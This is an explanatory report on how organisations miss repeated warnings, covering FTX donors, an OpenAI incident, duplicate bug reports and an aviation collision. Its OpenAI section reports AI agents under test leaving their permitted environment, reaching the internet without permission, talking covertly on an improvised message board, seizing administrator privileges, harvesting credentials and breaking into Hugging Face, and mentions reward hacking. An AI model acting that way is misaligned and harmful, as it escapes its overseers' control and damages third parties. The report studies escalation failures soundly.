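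The statement could have been more useful to charities, which had more reason to care about a donor's character. Effective Ventures paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Charities that had read a detailed account of the split might have asked for better evidence of FTX's finances, kept its donations in reserve or avoided praising Bankman-Fried. In 2022, Elon Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

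### How much was foreseeable

In hindsight, it is easy to overestimate what the warnings showed. Professional investors with a lot to lose put money into FTX, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave only about a 1.3% chance that customers would lose their funds. The former employee with the severance agreement thinks TIME's journalist probably picked the worst things anyone would say about Bankman-Fried, and doubts that these warning signs were enough to predict the fraud. FTX also had audited accounts, though someone replying to that employee's post noted that the auditors had not examined its internal controls.

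Prominent people attract complaints even when they behave well. A member in the *New Yorker* discussion imagines someone who seems ethical in 99.9% of his dealings. He would probably have no accusers after a hundred dealings, but about ten after ten thousand. This argument is a better reason to discount the vague Slack warning than the split at Alameda, where half of a 30-person firm left at once.

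An invented calculation shows how strong a warning the split could have been. Suppose that 2% of founders like Bankman-Fried commit a major fraud, and that half the staff walk out on 30% of those founders but on only 5% of the rest. After a walkout, the chance of fraud is

(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 11%.

Honest mismanagement would still be a much more likely explanation, so nobody could fairly have claimed to know that Bankman-Fried would commit fraud. But a charity about to accept millions of dollars from him would have good reason to investigate an 11% chance of fraud.

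Hindsight also misled people before the collapse, when FTX's success led them to discount the warnings of 2018. One former Alameda employee later wrote that those warnings came with gloomy predictions that events seemed to have proved false. The profits were evidence against the prediction that Alameda would fail. They were much weaker evidence that its accounts were in order, and almost no evidence that Bankman-Fried was honest, since a dishonest founder can make money for years.

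The former employee who had warned recruits concludes that charities should routinely check large donors, so that they don't have to wait for someone to raise a warning and for everyone to agree on what it means.

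## OpenAI staff saw early signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the environment they were allowed to use and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer by themselves. One group of OpenAI staff had seen agents breaking the rules in late May, more than six weeks earlier, and another had investigated them in June. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time, whereas none of the effective altruists who distrusted Bankman-Fried could have closed FTX.

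### What staff saw and whom it reached

In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI said that around 26 May an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and had found that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI did not name the team or say whom the team had told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and found that agents in the test were using a message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff determined the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says they "advised" this, which leaves unclear who made the final decision.

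A week later the agents' activity knocked out a software service that they shared. Responders investigating on 5 July found that someone had gained administrator privileges on it. They took the service offline, cut off the agents' access and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

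Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led staff to stop the tests and investigate what the agents had been doing. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by contacting the victim, a detail from a talk the company gave at a security conference.

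| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Who could have stopped the run | Whether the leaders of incident response heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An unnamed internal team | OpenAI did not say | Apparently not, since they did not know about the message board on 6 July |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | On-call staff advised on it, but OpenAI did not say who decided | Not about the message board, and OpenAI did not say whether they heard about the alert |
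| 5 July | Incident responders, after an automatic alert | OpenAI did not say, though responders took the shared service offline | Yes, but not about the message board |
| 19 July | Security staff, after an automatic alert | Responders, who stopped the tests | Yes |

OpenAI staff first noticed trouble 46 days before the breach, and the June alert came 14 days before it. OpenAI estimates that the automatic monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which is much later than staff noticed. But that estimate concerns only the events of July, so the same monitoring might also have caught the agents in May.

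As with the ignition switch at General Motors, different people knew different facts. The team in May knew that agents were sending messages and using the internet. The responders in June knew about the message board and the suspicious activity, and those in July knew that someone had taken control of the shared service. Anyone who knew all of this could have seen that agents kept finding ways round their restrictions and would probably try again once the tests restarted.

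Fortune (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages in early July and taken away their ability to post. If so, the leaders knew about the message board and chose a remedy that failed. OpenAI later said instead that rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board. On that account, the leaders had no reason to check whether the agents had set up a new board, because they had never heard of the old one.

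### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI described its responsibility differently in two texts it published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead of "could have".

"Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" means that a person or procedure fell short. OpenAI also admits in the blog summary that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It limited the technical report mainly to technical lessons and left the handling of such warnings to a separate review, so someone who reads only the technical report could conclude that the main failures were in software.

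Both texts appeal to hindsight, which excuses some decisions better than others. In May, nobody could have been expected to foresee an attack on Hugging Face, and the messages may have looked like a curiosity. But the team didn't need hindsight to see that the agents had broken a rule, because OpenAI had forbidden the internet access. By 27 June the responders also had a security alert and knew which test had caused it.

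IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the role of people and procedures. The security firm asks how OpenAI failed to isolate its agents and why it still lacked sufficient monitoring.

### Why security leaders did not hear

WIRED reported that it was unclear why staff who knew about the message board had apparently not told Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, or the other executives responsible. When asked, a spokesperson repeated the "could have" wording and said OpenAI was still working on coordination and response. Stuckey had written on X that his team was unaware of the agents' covert communications in early July and was pursuing a very different theory. His post explains why the leaders restarted the tests, but not why nobody had told them about the message board.

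No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI kept quiet because they assumed someone else would report the problem, though the timeline is compatible with that explanation. The team in May might have assumed that security staff could see any unauthorised internet access, and the June responders might have assumed that the researchers running the test had already told their managers. The timeline can't show what people assumed, whereas at General Motors Valukas could ask the people involved. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI brought in, assessed how the models had behaved. In August, OpenAI was still examining how staff had handled the early signs, in a review overseen by its board-level Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026).

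The team in May might have told a manager or the researchers responsible for the run, who then did not pass the news on. OpenAI says only that the news was not apparent to the leaders of incident response several weeks later. If the team did tell someone, the fault lies with the people who failed to escalate the news, and it would be wrong to blame the team for staying silent.

If the staff who saw the early signs told nobody, the most likely reason is that they didn't see the activity as a security matter. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It also describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, as a common problem in training. Researchers who regularly see agents cheat might regard an agent that gets onto the internet without permission to find an answer as another example of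 reward hacking, while a security specialist would regard it as an intrusion. General Motors engineers made a similar mistake when they classified stalling as a customer satisfaction issue.

This would be close to normalisation of deviance, which helps explain how NASA kept flying space shuttles with known faults. But OpenAI has not described how the team reacted in May, and its members may never have been alarmed.

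There is even less evidence that fear explains the silence in May. OpenAI later dismissed safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but this happened after the breach, so it cannot explain the earlier silence.

On 27 June, the alert reached people whose job was to deal with it, so silence was not the problem. They investigated and found the right test, but misjudged how serious the activity was. More reports of the same activity would probably not have changed their advice. It might have changed if a colleague had told them about May's unauthorised internet access, because they would have known that the behaviour had already occurred elsewhere and could not have treated it as peculiar to one test.

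The problem in early July was missing information. The leaders knew that something was wrong and were willing to take a service offline on a holiday weekend, so they probably wouldn't have ignored a report about the message board. One more report might have made a bigger difference then than at any other point in the timeline. Someone who had seen the board would have had to realise that it was relevant to the outage and report it between 5 July and the restart on 7 July.

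### The warnings that reached executives

In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, The New York Times (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that two other employees had emailed top executives about a closely related problem months before the breach. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

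Unlike the eight engineers in the night-shift example, these two people put a specific concern in writing and sent it to executives with the power to act. Neither diffusion of responsibility nor fear stopped them. The executives replied but gave more weight to the release date.

In their emails, employees also identified a real gap in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI later admitted that its system for scanning a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour was not running on the tests that led to the breach. The employees were warning about what OpenAI would fail to notice, which doesn't mean they had predicted an attack on another company. An executive under pressure could more easily put off that kind of warning than a report that agents had already broken out.

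The team that saw the agents on the internet in May had that kind of evidence. If somebody had attached it to the employees' complaint, the executives would have been deciding about something that had already happened. No public evidence shows that the two groups knew of each other, and the emails may predate anything the agents did that was worth attaching.

The New York Times had seen the messages, so its account does not depend only on the memories of two anonymous employees. The newspaper disclosed that it had sued OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and had slowed some of its AI development. He also said OpenAI needed to move faster on security. In the reply the newspaper quoted, he didn't mention the emails or dispute what the executives wrote.

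Employees told the newspaper that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers had brushed them aside or acted too slowly each time. An employee who had seen this happen might well not bother to report the next concern. The account supports the idea that OpenAI staff later kept quiet because they thought reporting was useless, but it can't show that this was why the team kept quiet in May. Members of that team may never have heard about the emails. The account also shows that some employees kept raising concerns after they had reason to think it was useless.

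People outside the company had similar trouble. In September Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, used OpenAI's official reporting programme to report a flaw that could expose a user's private chat logs. Not much happened until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Resubmitting the report through the programme would probably have achieved less than one message to somebody who could assign the work. Most people who find a flaw have no friends at OpenAI, so Wardle's solution would not help them.

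### Robinson's criticism of the culture

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in October 2026, thinks the company's problem is more fundamental than a few missed messages. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his departure in an essay for The Atlantic, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and issued his own warning.

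Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems come up. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him saying that OpenAI's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wants AI companies to learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which plan for failures before they happen. He also wants scientists to find ways to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

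Robinson's description fits the advice of 27 June better than it fits the silence in May. Staff who expect to fix problems as they arise have a reason to let a test run after a worrying alert. But Robinson's job was to write about safety at launches, and he was describing the company as a whole. The on-call staff may have had a narrower reason, such as believing that the agents could not get any further.

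Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that Robinson called such incidents typical of the industry, given how quickly and flexibly people work. If he is right, replacing the people who were on call in June would change little. He also thinks the industry should look beyond specific rules and new laws to its culture. At a company that puts launch dates first, staff can follow an escalation rule and still decide that each alert isn't serious enough to delay a test.

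Futility seems to best explain Robinson's decision to leave. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but thought this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. Speaking up can be futile even when managers agree with the critic, if the company goes straight from one launch to the next and they never find time to change anything.

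OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both by October, so the answer is partly true. However, most of its announced pauses came after the breach, which is what Robinson means by fixing problems after they appear.

### New rules for stopping a test

The changes OpenAI announced in August deal mainly with reports that get lost and alerts that nobody acts on. The company said it would add a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure will list the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised communication between agents, both of which the team had seen in May. It will cover problems that employees notice as well as those that software detects, and it will name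 the teams that must take part in the response.

OpenAI also promised to settle who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The promise suggests that this was not clear enough in June, when on-call staff gave advice and the test carried on.

Automatic alerts now go to researchers and security engineers, and OpenAI aims to send them within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. For the most severe alerts, the people on call have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a good enough reason under the new rule.

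Suppose, for example, that responders receive 50 severe alerts, only one of which is real, and can quickly rule out 40 of the false ones. Each of the remaining ten has a 10% chance of being real. Responders who stop a test only when danger seems more likely than not will let all ten tests continue, including the dangerous one. Under the new rule, they pause all ten, which stops the dangerous test but also interrupts nine harmless ones. After a few months of this, they may come under pressure to call doubtful alerts false.

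OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the people it alerts do not respond in time. In the volunteer's dilemma, the danger continues if everyone waits for someone else to act, but this software would stop the test. That would protect against diffusion of responsibility, though nobody has shown that such diffusion played a part in the breach. The software would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the people on call responded and judged that the test could continue.

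None of this helps if nobody detects the activity. In September OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. A review of earlier records found other unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. The company then paused training of its most advanced models.

The new procedure would also have done little to help the two employees who wrote to executives. It covers model behaviour, and their complaint was about monitoring that the company had left out. The executives had already rejected that complaint, so a clearer route to them would have led to the same answer. The employees would have needed someone above the executives, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, to reconsider the decision.

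OpenAI's leaders have shown one sign of becoming more willing to listen. On 28 September, according to The New York Times, the company said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Staff who had come to think reporting was useless now had a case in which it had stopped a launch. But by then the breach had made such concerns much harder to dismiss, and the attorneys general of 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its evidence.

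## Repeated reports of a known fault in software and aviation

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives got an answer, so they knew somebody had read their warning. Engineers who run into a software fault often don't report it because they only assume that its maintainers already know. In *The "They know it's a problem"-Syndrome*, Limoncelli (2013) describes asking fellow system administrators whether they had reported some awkward workaround. They would answer no, "they know it's a problem". One man who said this was responsible for the task himself, so his colleagues could have discovered the fault only by doing the task while he was on holiday.

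Miller develops WorldEdit, an add-on for the game Minecraft, and describes the same assumption among its users in *Pride & Bug Reports*. When somebody complains online about a fault, others reply that everyone knows that version is faulty. Miller sometimes finds such a thread about a fault she has never heard of and asks for details. Unless hers is the first reply, she rarely gets any, because readers assume that the person who complained has already contacted her. Developers remember such cases because they are irritating, so these accounts can't show how often this happens.

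Limoncelli would rather receive a duplicate report than none, and simple arithmetic supports this preference. Suppose a fault will waste 50 hours of people's time if nobody reports it, and a user is 90% sure that somebody already has. A report from this user saves five hours on average and takes the maintainers perhaps 20 minutes to read. Staying silent would be better only if the user were more than 99% sure. But this assumes the fault is real and the maintainers have time to read the report.

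### What duplicate bug reports add

*Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* (Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues, 2008) examines fault reports for Eclipse, a tool for writing software. When several people report the same fault, Eclipse's developers choose one main report and close the others as duplicates, usually discarding what they contain. Between October 2001 and December 2007, Eclipse received 211,843 reports, of which 27,838 were duplicates of 16,511 main reports. The researchers compared each main report with a version that also included everything in its duplicates.

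| Average per fault | Main report alone | With its duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| People reporting it | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Operating systems | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Versions of the software | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Different screenshots | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Different crash traces | 0.24 | 0.53 |

A crash trace lists what the program was doing when it failed, which helps developers find the faulty code. The duplicate reports more than doubled the number of different traces. Still, about 70% of the traces in the duplicates repeated one the developers already had, and it took about six duplicates to produce one new trace.

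Bettenburg and colleagues measured how much information the duplicate reports added, but not whether developers fixed the faults any faster. Developers had told them in an earlier survey that the extra details helped, though the researchers acknowledge that such details can also distract.

The researchers did test one practical benefit of duplicates, which was helping to assign bugs to the right developer. They trained a program to predict from a report's text who would fix the fault, then tried it on later reports. Trained only on main reports, the better of their two methods picked the right developer first 23.2% of the time and included that person in its top five choices 50.8% of the time. Adding the duplicates raised these figures to 25.5% and 56.0%. The other method improved less, and the change in its first-choice accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

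The gain is real but modest, and it may not be due entirely to the duplicates. Adding them nearly tripled the text the program learned from, and the researchers did not check whether the same number of reports about other faults would have helped as much. The test also shows only that old duplicates help to assign later faults, not that a second report of a fault brings it to the right developer sooner.

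Duplicates also take time, because somebody has to read and recognise each one. *The bug report duplication problem*, a study of private and open-source projects, found that duplicates wasted considerable time, and that analysing and checking a report sometimes took more than 20 minutes. If every Eclipse duplicate had taken 20 minutes, the project would have spent about 9,300 hours on them, or nearly one full-time job for six years. The true figure was probably lower. Alan Page, a testing director at Microsoft whom Bettenburg and colleagues cite, says that experienced staff can often spot a duplicate within minutes. He also warns that projects which scold people for sending duplicates may discourage them from reporting new faults.

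### When maintainers have too much to read

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in it. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his complaint that an endless stream of "slop", meaning worthless AI-generated reports, took a serious mental toll and could take a long time to debunk.

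LWN describes the milder remedies Stenberg had tried. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the payments gave people too strong a reason to make up problems. Curl therefore stopped paying for reports but still welcomed valid ones.

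Reports of invented flaws take up the same people's time as duplicates. Each may take longer to deal with, since a maintainer can close a duplicate as soon as she recognises it, but has to establish that the code works before she can reject an invented flaw. Suppose she can check 30 reports a week, and ten of the reports that arrive describe real flaws. If 40 arrive, she will find seven or eight of the ten on average, but if 300 arrive, she will find only one. With such a backlog, a second report of a real flaw has some value even if it contains nothing new, because it gives her another chance of coming across the flaw. But if everyone reports twice, the backlog doubles and she is no more likely to find any given flaw.

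AI can also produce good reports. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. From about March 2026, the reports reaching curl were much better, though dealing with them was still chaotic. If twenty people run the same AI tool on the same code, they may all report the same real flaw with the same evidence. Their duplicates would lack the extra details that Eclipse's users provided by coming across faults on different computers.

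### What makes a repeat useful

Another report of a known fault is worth reading if it could change what the recipient does. Suppose seven engineers have told Ruth's manager that nobody watches the test system at night. Ruth could usefully add a new condition (nobody watches it on Sunday afternoons either), the fault's frequency (tests failed unnoticed on six of the last ten nights) or its severity (one of those failures deleted a customer's files). Ruth could also offer a reproducible example, such as a harmless test that triggers an alarm at 11 p.m., so the manager can see for herself that nobody responds until morning.

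Several incomplete reports, taken together, can sometimes show developers when a fault occurs. Miller explains that some faults appear only on certain set-ups, and that developers may have to compare several people's reports to find what the affected users have in common, which no single user could tell them.

Reporting a known fault again is useful if the recipient thinks it no longer occurs. One Eclipse user filed a duplicate more than eight months after the main report, complaining of having raised the problem several times. Bettenburg and colleagues recommend letting users renew an old report to show that a fault persists, without creating a new entry. Security researchers often rely instead on a deadline after which they publish the flaw.

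The number of reports can be a misleading guide to how common a fault is. One Eclipse fault had 40 reports, all from one user within one minute, probably sent by an automatic tool. Another, which made computers run out of memory, had reports from 33 users over almost 900 days. A list sorted by number of reports would put the first fault above the second, although the second affected many more people.

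### The collision near Reagan National Airport

Aviation authorities collect repeated reports hoping to notice a danger before it kills anyone. On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated.

The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the east bank of the Potomac River and crossed the approach to runway 33. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The gap narrowed if the helicopter flew further out over the river, and the chart set no limit on how far out it could fly.

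Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile (about 6,000 feet) of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That is about 390 a month, or 1.6% of commercial flights in and out of the airport. Radar can't show whether the pilots had each other in sight and were keeping a safe distance, so the total is not a count of near misses. In 85 of these cases, more than two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

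Pilots and air traffic controllers also reported close calls themselves.

| Who reported | Period | All reports about the airport | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, voluntarily | February 2020 to October 2024 | 16,116 | 85 |
| Controllers, voluntarily | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 | 26 |
| Controllers, as required | March 2013 to March 2024 | 172,518 | 90 |

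Pilots reported about 18 close calls a year, while radar recorded about 26 encounters a year under the stricter definition. Nobody has matched the two lists event by event, but pilots were evidently not all leaving the reporting to somebody else. Only about one in 1,900 of the mandatory reports concerned a close call with a helicopter, so someone reading them in order of arrival would have had little chance of noticing a pattern.

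The Army's systems contained no reports of near misses or hazards in the area, although military helicopters made 79% of the flights on the helicopter routes near the airport. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026), who led the NTSB's review of the safety data, found that few Army personnel took part in voluntary reporting. She also found that helicopter operators didn't know when they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner. Army pilots who never learned of a close call could not have reported it, even if they felt safe speaking up.

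### Where the controllers' warnings stopped

Controllers at the airport's tower raised the danger of the route itself. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided, a working group of controllers formally proposed moving that part of Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. The proposal went to the tower's manager. One member of the group knew of no action or formal reply, and another recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. Members said the group had since raised the idea again. The NTSB could not obtain any written record of the requests or the answers.

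The group later made a more modest request, asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart as a warning to pilots. It had chosen them using automated reports of risky encounters, and the aircraft later collided at one of them. In 2023 the request reached the FAA office that produces the charts. The office made other changes the group wanted but left out the hotspots, saying that the term applies to movements on the ground and that the chart's specification did not allow for hotspots.

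A chart office can reject a request for a symbol without deciding whether the danger is real. Nobody at the FAA appears to have taken up that question, so nobody was effectively responsible for the danger, much as with the recall decision at General Motors. The controllers had repeated their warning and supported it with data, as people are advised to do when they raise a concern again. Sending the same request to the same office would probably have failed for the same reason, so they needed to reach somebody who could move the route.

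Price reports that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. That fear may have kept other controllers quiet, but the working group still made its proposals. Price also describes the group's efforts as largely informal, which would explain the missing documents and may have made the proposals easier to ignore.

The Board found that the safety data contained evidence of the risk, but the organisations involved knew little about it. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely add up the radar records. The airline had found no reason to review runway 33, and representatives of the pilots' and controllers' unions said the safety data they knew of had not shown an increased risk. The NTSB's summary of the case, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists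 the failure to review available data and to act on recommendations as part of the accident's probable cause.

The investigators already knew where to look, so they could search the records for helicopters near one airport. An analyst in 2023 would have had to pick out this danger from many others across the country. That difficulty is a fair defence of an analyst who missed the pattern, but a weaker one for managers who had heard from the working group exactly where the danger was.

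### Whether people had got used to the danger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her account of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that the gas would not damage the seals, but from 1981 engineers found damaged seals in some of the boosters recovered after flights. After investigating, they concluded that enough of the seal remained to be safe and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Managers found their evidence too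 weak, and the launch went ahead. A joint failed and all seven crew members died. Vaughan argued that misconduct could not explain the decision, because NASA's managers had mostly followed the organisation's own rules.

Her account fits how people flew and controlled aircraft around the airport. Controllers often relied on visual separation, in which a pilot says he can see another aircraft and promises to avoid it. Homendy (2026), the Board's chairwoman, explains in her statement to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that because visual separation had worked repeatedly, controllers could find it harder to notice when a pilot did something else. On the night of the collision, the controller approved visual separation for the helicopter twice.

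Flying above the height limit had also become common. In the 13 months up to the collision, 49% of helicopter flights on the relevant part of Route 4 exceeded it at least once. An Army pilot who assesses other pilots testified that nobody would reasonably expect an error of 50 or 70 feet to cause a catastrophe. But under the approach to runway 33, a helicopter at 200 feet had about 75 feet to spare, so such an error could use up almost all of the gap. Pilots who didn't know how small the gap was had never recognised the danger, so they had not become used to it.

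Vaughan's account fits the FAA's inaction less well. NASA's engineers studied the damaged seals and wrote down why they considered the damage acceptable. The FAA did not routinely add up the close encounters and could not produce records of the annual reviews it was supposed to do for the helicopter chart. Nothing suggests that anyone examined the total and accepted it. The controllers in the working group, who had the most experience of the danger, were still trying to reduce it about ten years after their first proposal.

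A long run of close encounters without a crash is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each of the 85 closest encounters had a 1% chance of ending in a collision, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 85 without one would be

0.99^85 ≈ 43%.

The record up to December 2024 would have looked quite normal even if the risk was high enough to cause a collision about every four years.

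### When a count helps

The same records could make the airport look dangerous or ordinary, depending on what people counted. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near Reagan National, pilots received 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which placed the airport 114th out of 257. That ranking would have given an analyst little reason to worry, but it left out conflicts where jets approaching runway 33 crossed Route 4, because they crossed well below 900 feet and the system does not give these orders below that height. The FAA's data-sharing programme used the orders to identify some risk further from the runway, near two bridges, but could not detect the danger closer in.

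A count is therefore useful only if it covers the place and conditions where the danger arises, uses one definition throughout, and allows for the amount of traffic. A busy airport will have more encounters than a quiet one even if each flight is equally safe. A count of people's reports should also distinguish many witnesses from one witness reporting many times, as the two Eclipse faults show.

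A problem can go unnoticed when reports of it are held in separate systems, even if every report is accurate. The Board's investigators reviewed six systems for reporting incidents and four for recording aircraft positions, and different organisations had access to different ones. A pilot's report, a controller's report and a radar record might all describe the same near miss, or three different ones. Until somebody combined the records, each new report could look like an isolated event that had ended safely, and more reports would not have made the pattern easier to see.

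Deciding in advance how many incidents require action would help with this. Suppose the FAA had appointed one official to review Route 4 after every ten encounters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. At the average rate, the tenth encounter after the start of October 2021 would have come in less than five months. The official might have kept the route for security reasons, but would have had to explain why in writing, and the controllers would have known whom to challenge. Instead, the FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision and about twelve years after the controllers first proposed moving it.

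## Experiments on what changes when a known fact is stated publicly

Another report about a software fault or a helicopter route was useful when the recipient learned something new from it. Publicly stating a fact that everyone knows can still matter because listeners learn what the other listeners know, as the diners with sauce on their faces did. The muddy-children puzzle works the same way, and the version with three children shows exactly which level of knowledge the announcement adds.

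### Three muddy children

Lily, Max and Nora all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father tells all three together that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks several times whether anyone knows that their own forehead is muddy, and the children answer at the same time. They are honest and reason perfectly.

All three answer no to the first two questions and yes to the third. Lily reasons as follows.

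1. Suppose my forehead is clean. Then Max can see only one muddy forehead, Nora's.
2. Max would wonder whether his own was clean too. If it was, Nora would have seen no mud at all, so she would have said yes to the first question.
3. She said no, so Max would have realised that he was muddy and said yes to the second question.
4. He said no as well, so my forehead can't be clean.

Max and Nora reason in the same way. Yet each child could see two muddy foreheads from the start, so they all knew p, the fact that at least one child was muddy, before their father said it. Each also knew that the others knew p. For example, Lily could see Max looking at Nora's muddy forehead. Both E(p) and E(E(p)) were therefore already true.

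The next layer was missing, because Lily didn't know that Max knew that Nora knew someone was muddy. As far as Lily could tell, her own forehead could have been clean. In that case, Max might have thought his was clean too, and that Nora therefore saw no mud and didn't know anyone was muddy. The father's announcement ruled this out because everyone heard him make it. With k muddy children, the first k − 1 layers hold before the announcement, but the kth does not.

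If the father had instead whispered the same sentence to each child separately, they would have kept saying no forever. The public announcement takes time to work, so somebody who left after the second question would have thought it had made no difference.

The children can learn from one another's silence only because each would say yes as soon as they knew. Ruth can't learn the same way from her seven colleagues' silence, because they may be afraid to speak. The puzzle proves that a public statement of a known fact can matter, but only experiments can show whether it matters to ordinary people.

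### A butcher and a baker

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker, reports experiments on what changes when a known fact is stated publicly. There were four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker, who could work alone for a safe return or try to work with a partner for a larger one. Trying was risky because it paid off only if the partner tried too.

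The researchers varied how the two merchants learned what they could earn together. In the private condition, each found out separately. In the shared condition, a messenger told both, and in the common-knowledge condition, they heard it over a loudspeaker. More participants took the risk after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition, although the possible earnings were the same.

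A made-up example shows why the loudspeaker might matter. Suppose a merchant earns $1 working alone, $1.50 if both try to work together, and nothing if he tries and the other doesn't. The baker should try only if he thinks the butcher is more than two-thirds likely to try as well. If he has heard the offer privately, he has little reason to think so. Even if he knows that the butcher has heard it too, he still has to consider whether the butcher knows that he has heard it. When the offer comes over a loudspeaker, each knows that the other has heard it, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

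Common knowledge makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. A baker who expects the butcher to play safe still does better by playing safe himself, however loud the announcement was.

De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, call this mutualistic cooperation because both sides gain. They contrast it with altruism, in which one person gives something up to help another. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), researchers had studied mutualistic cooperation much less than altruism.

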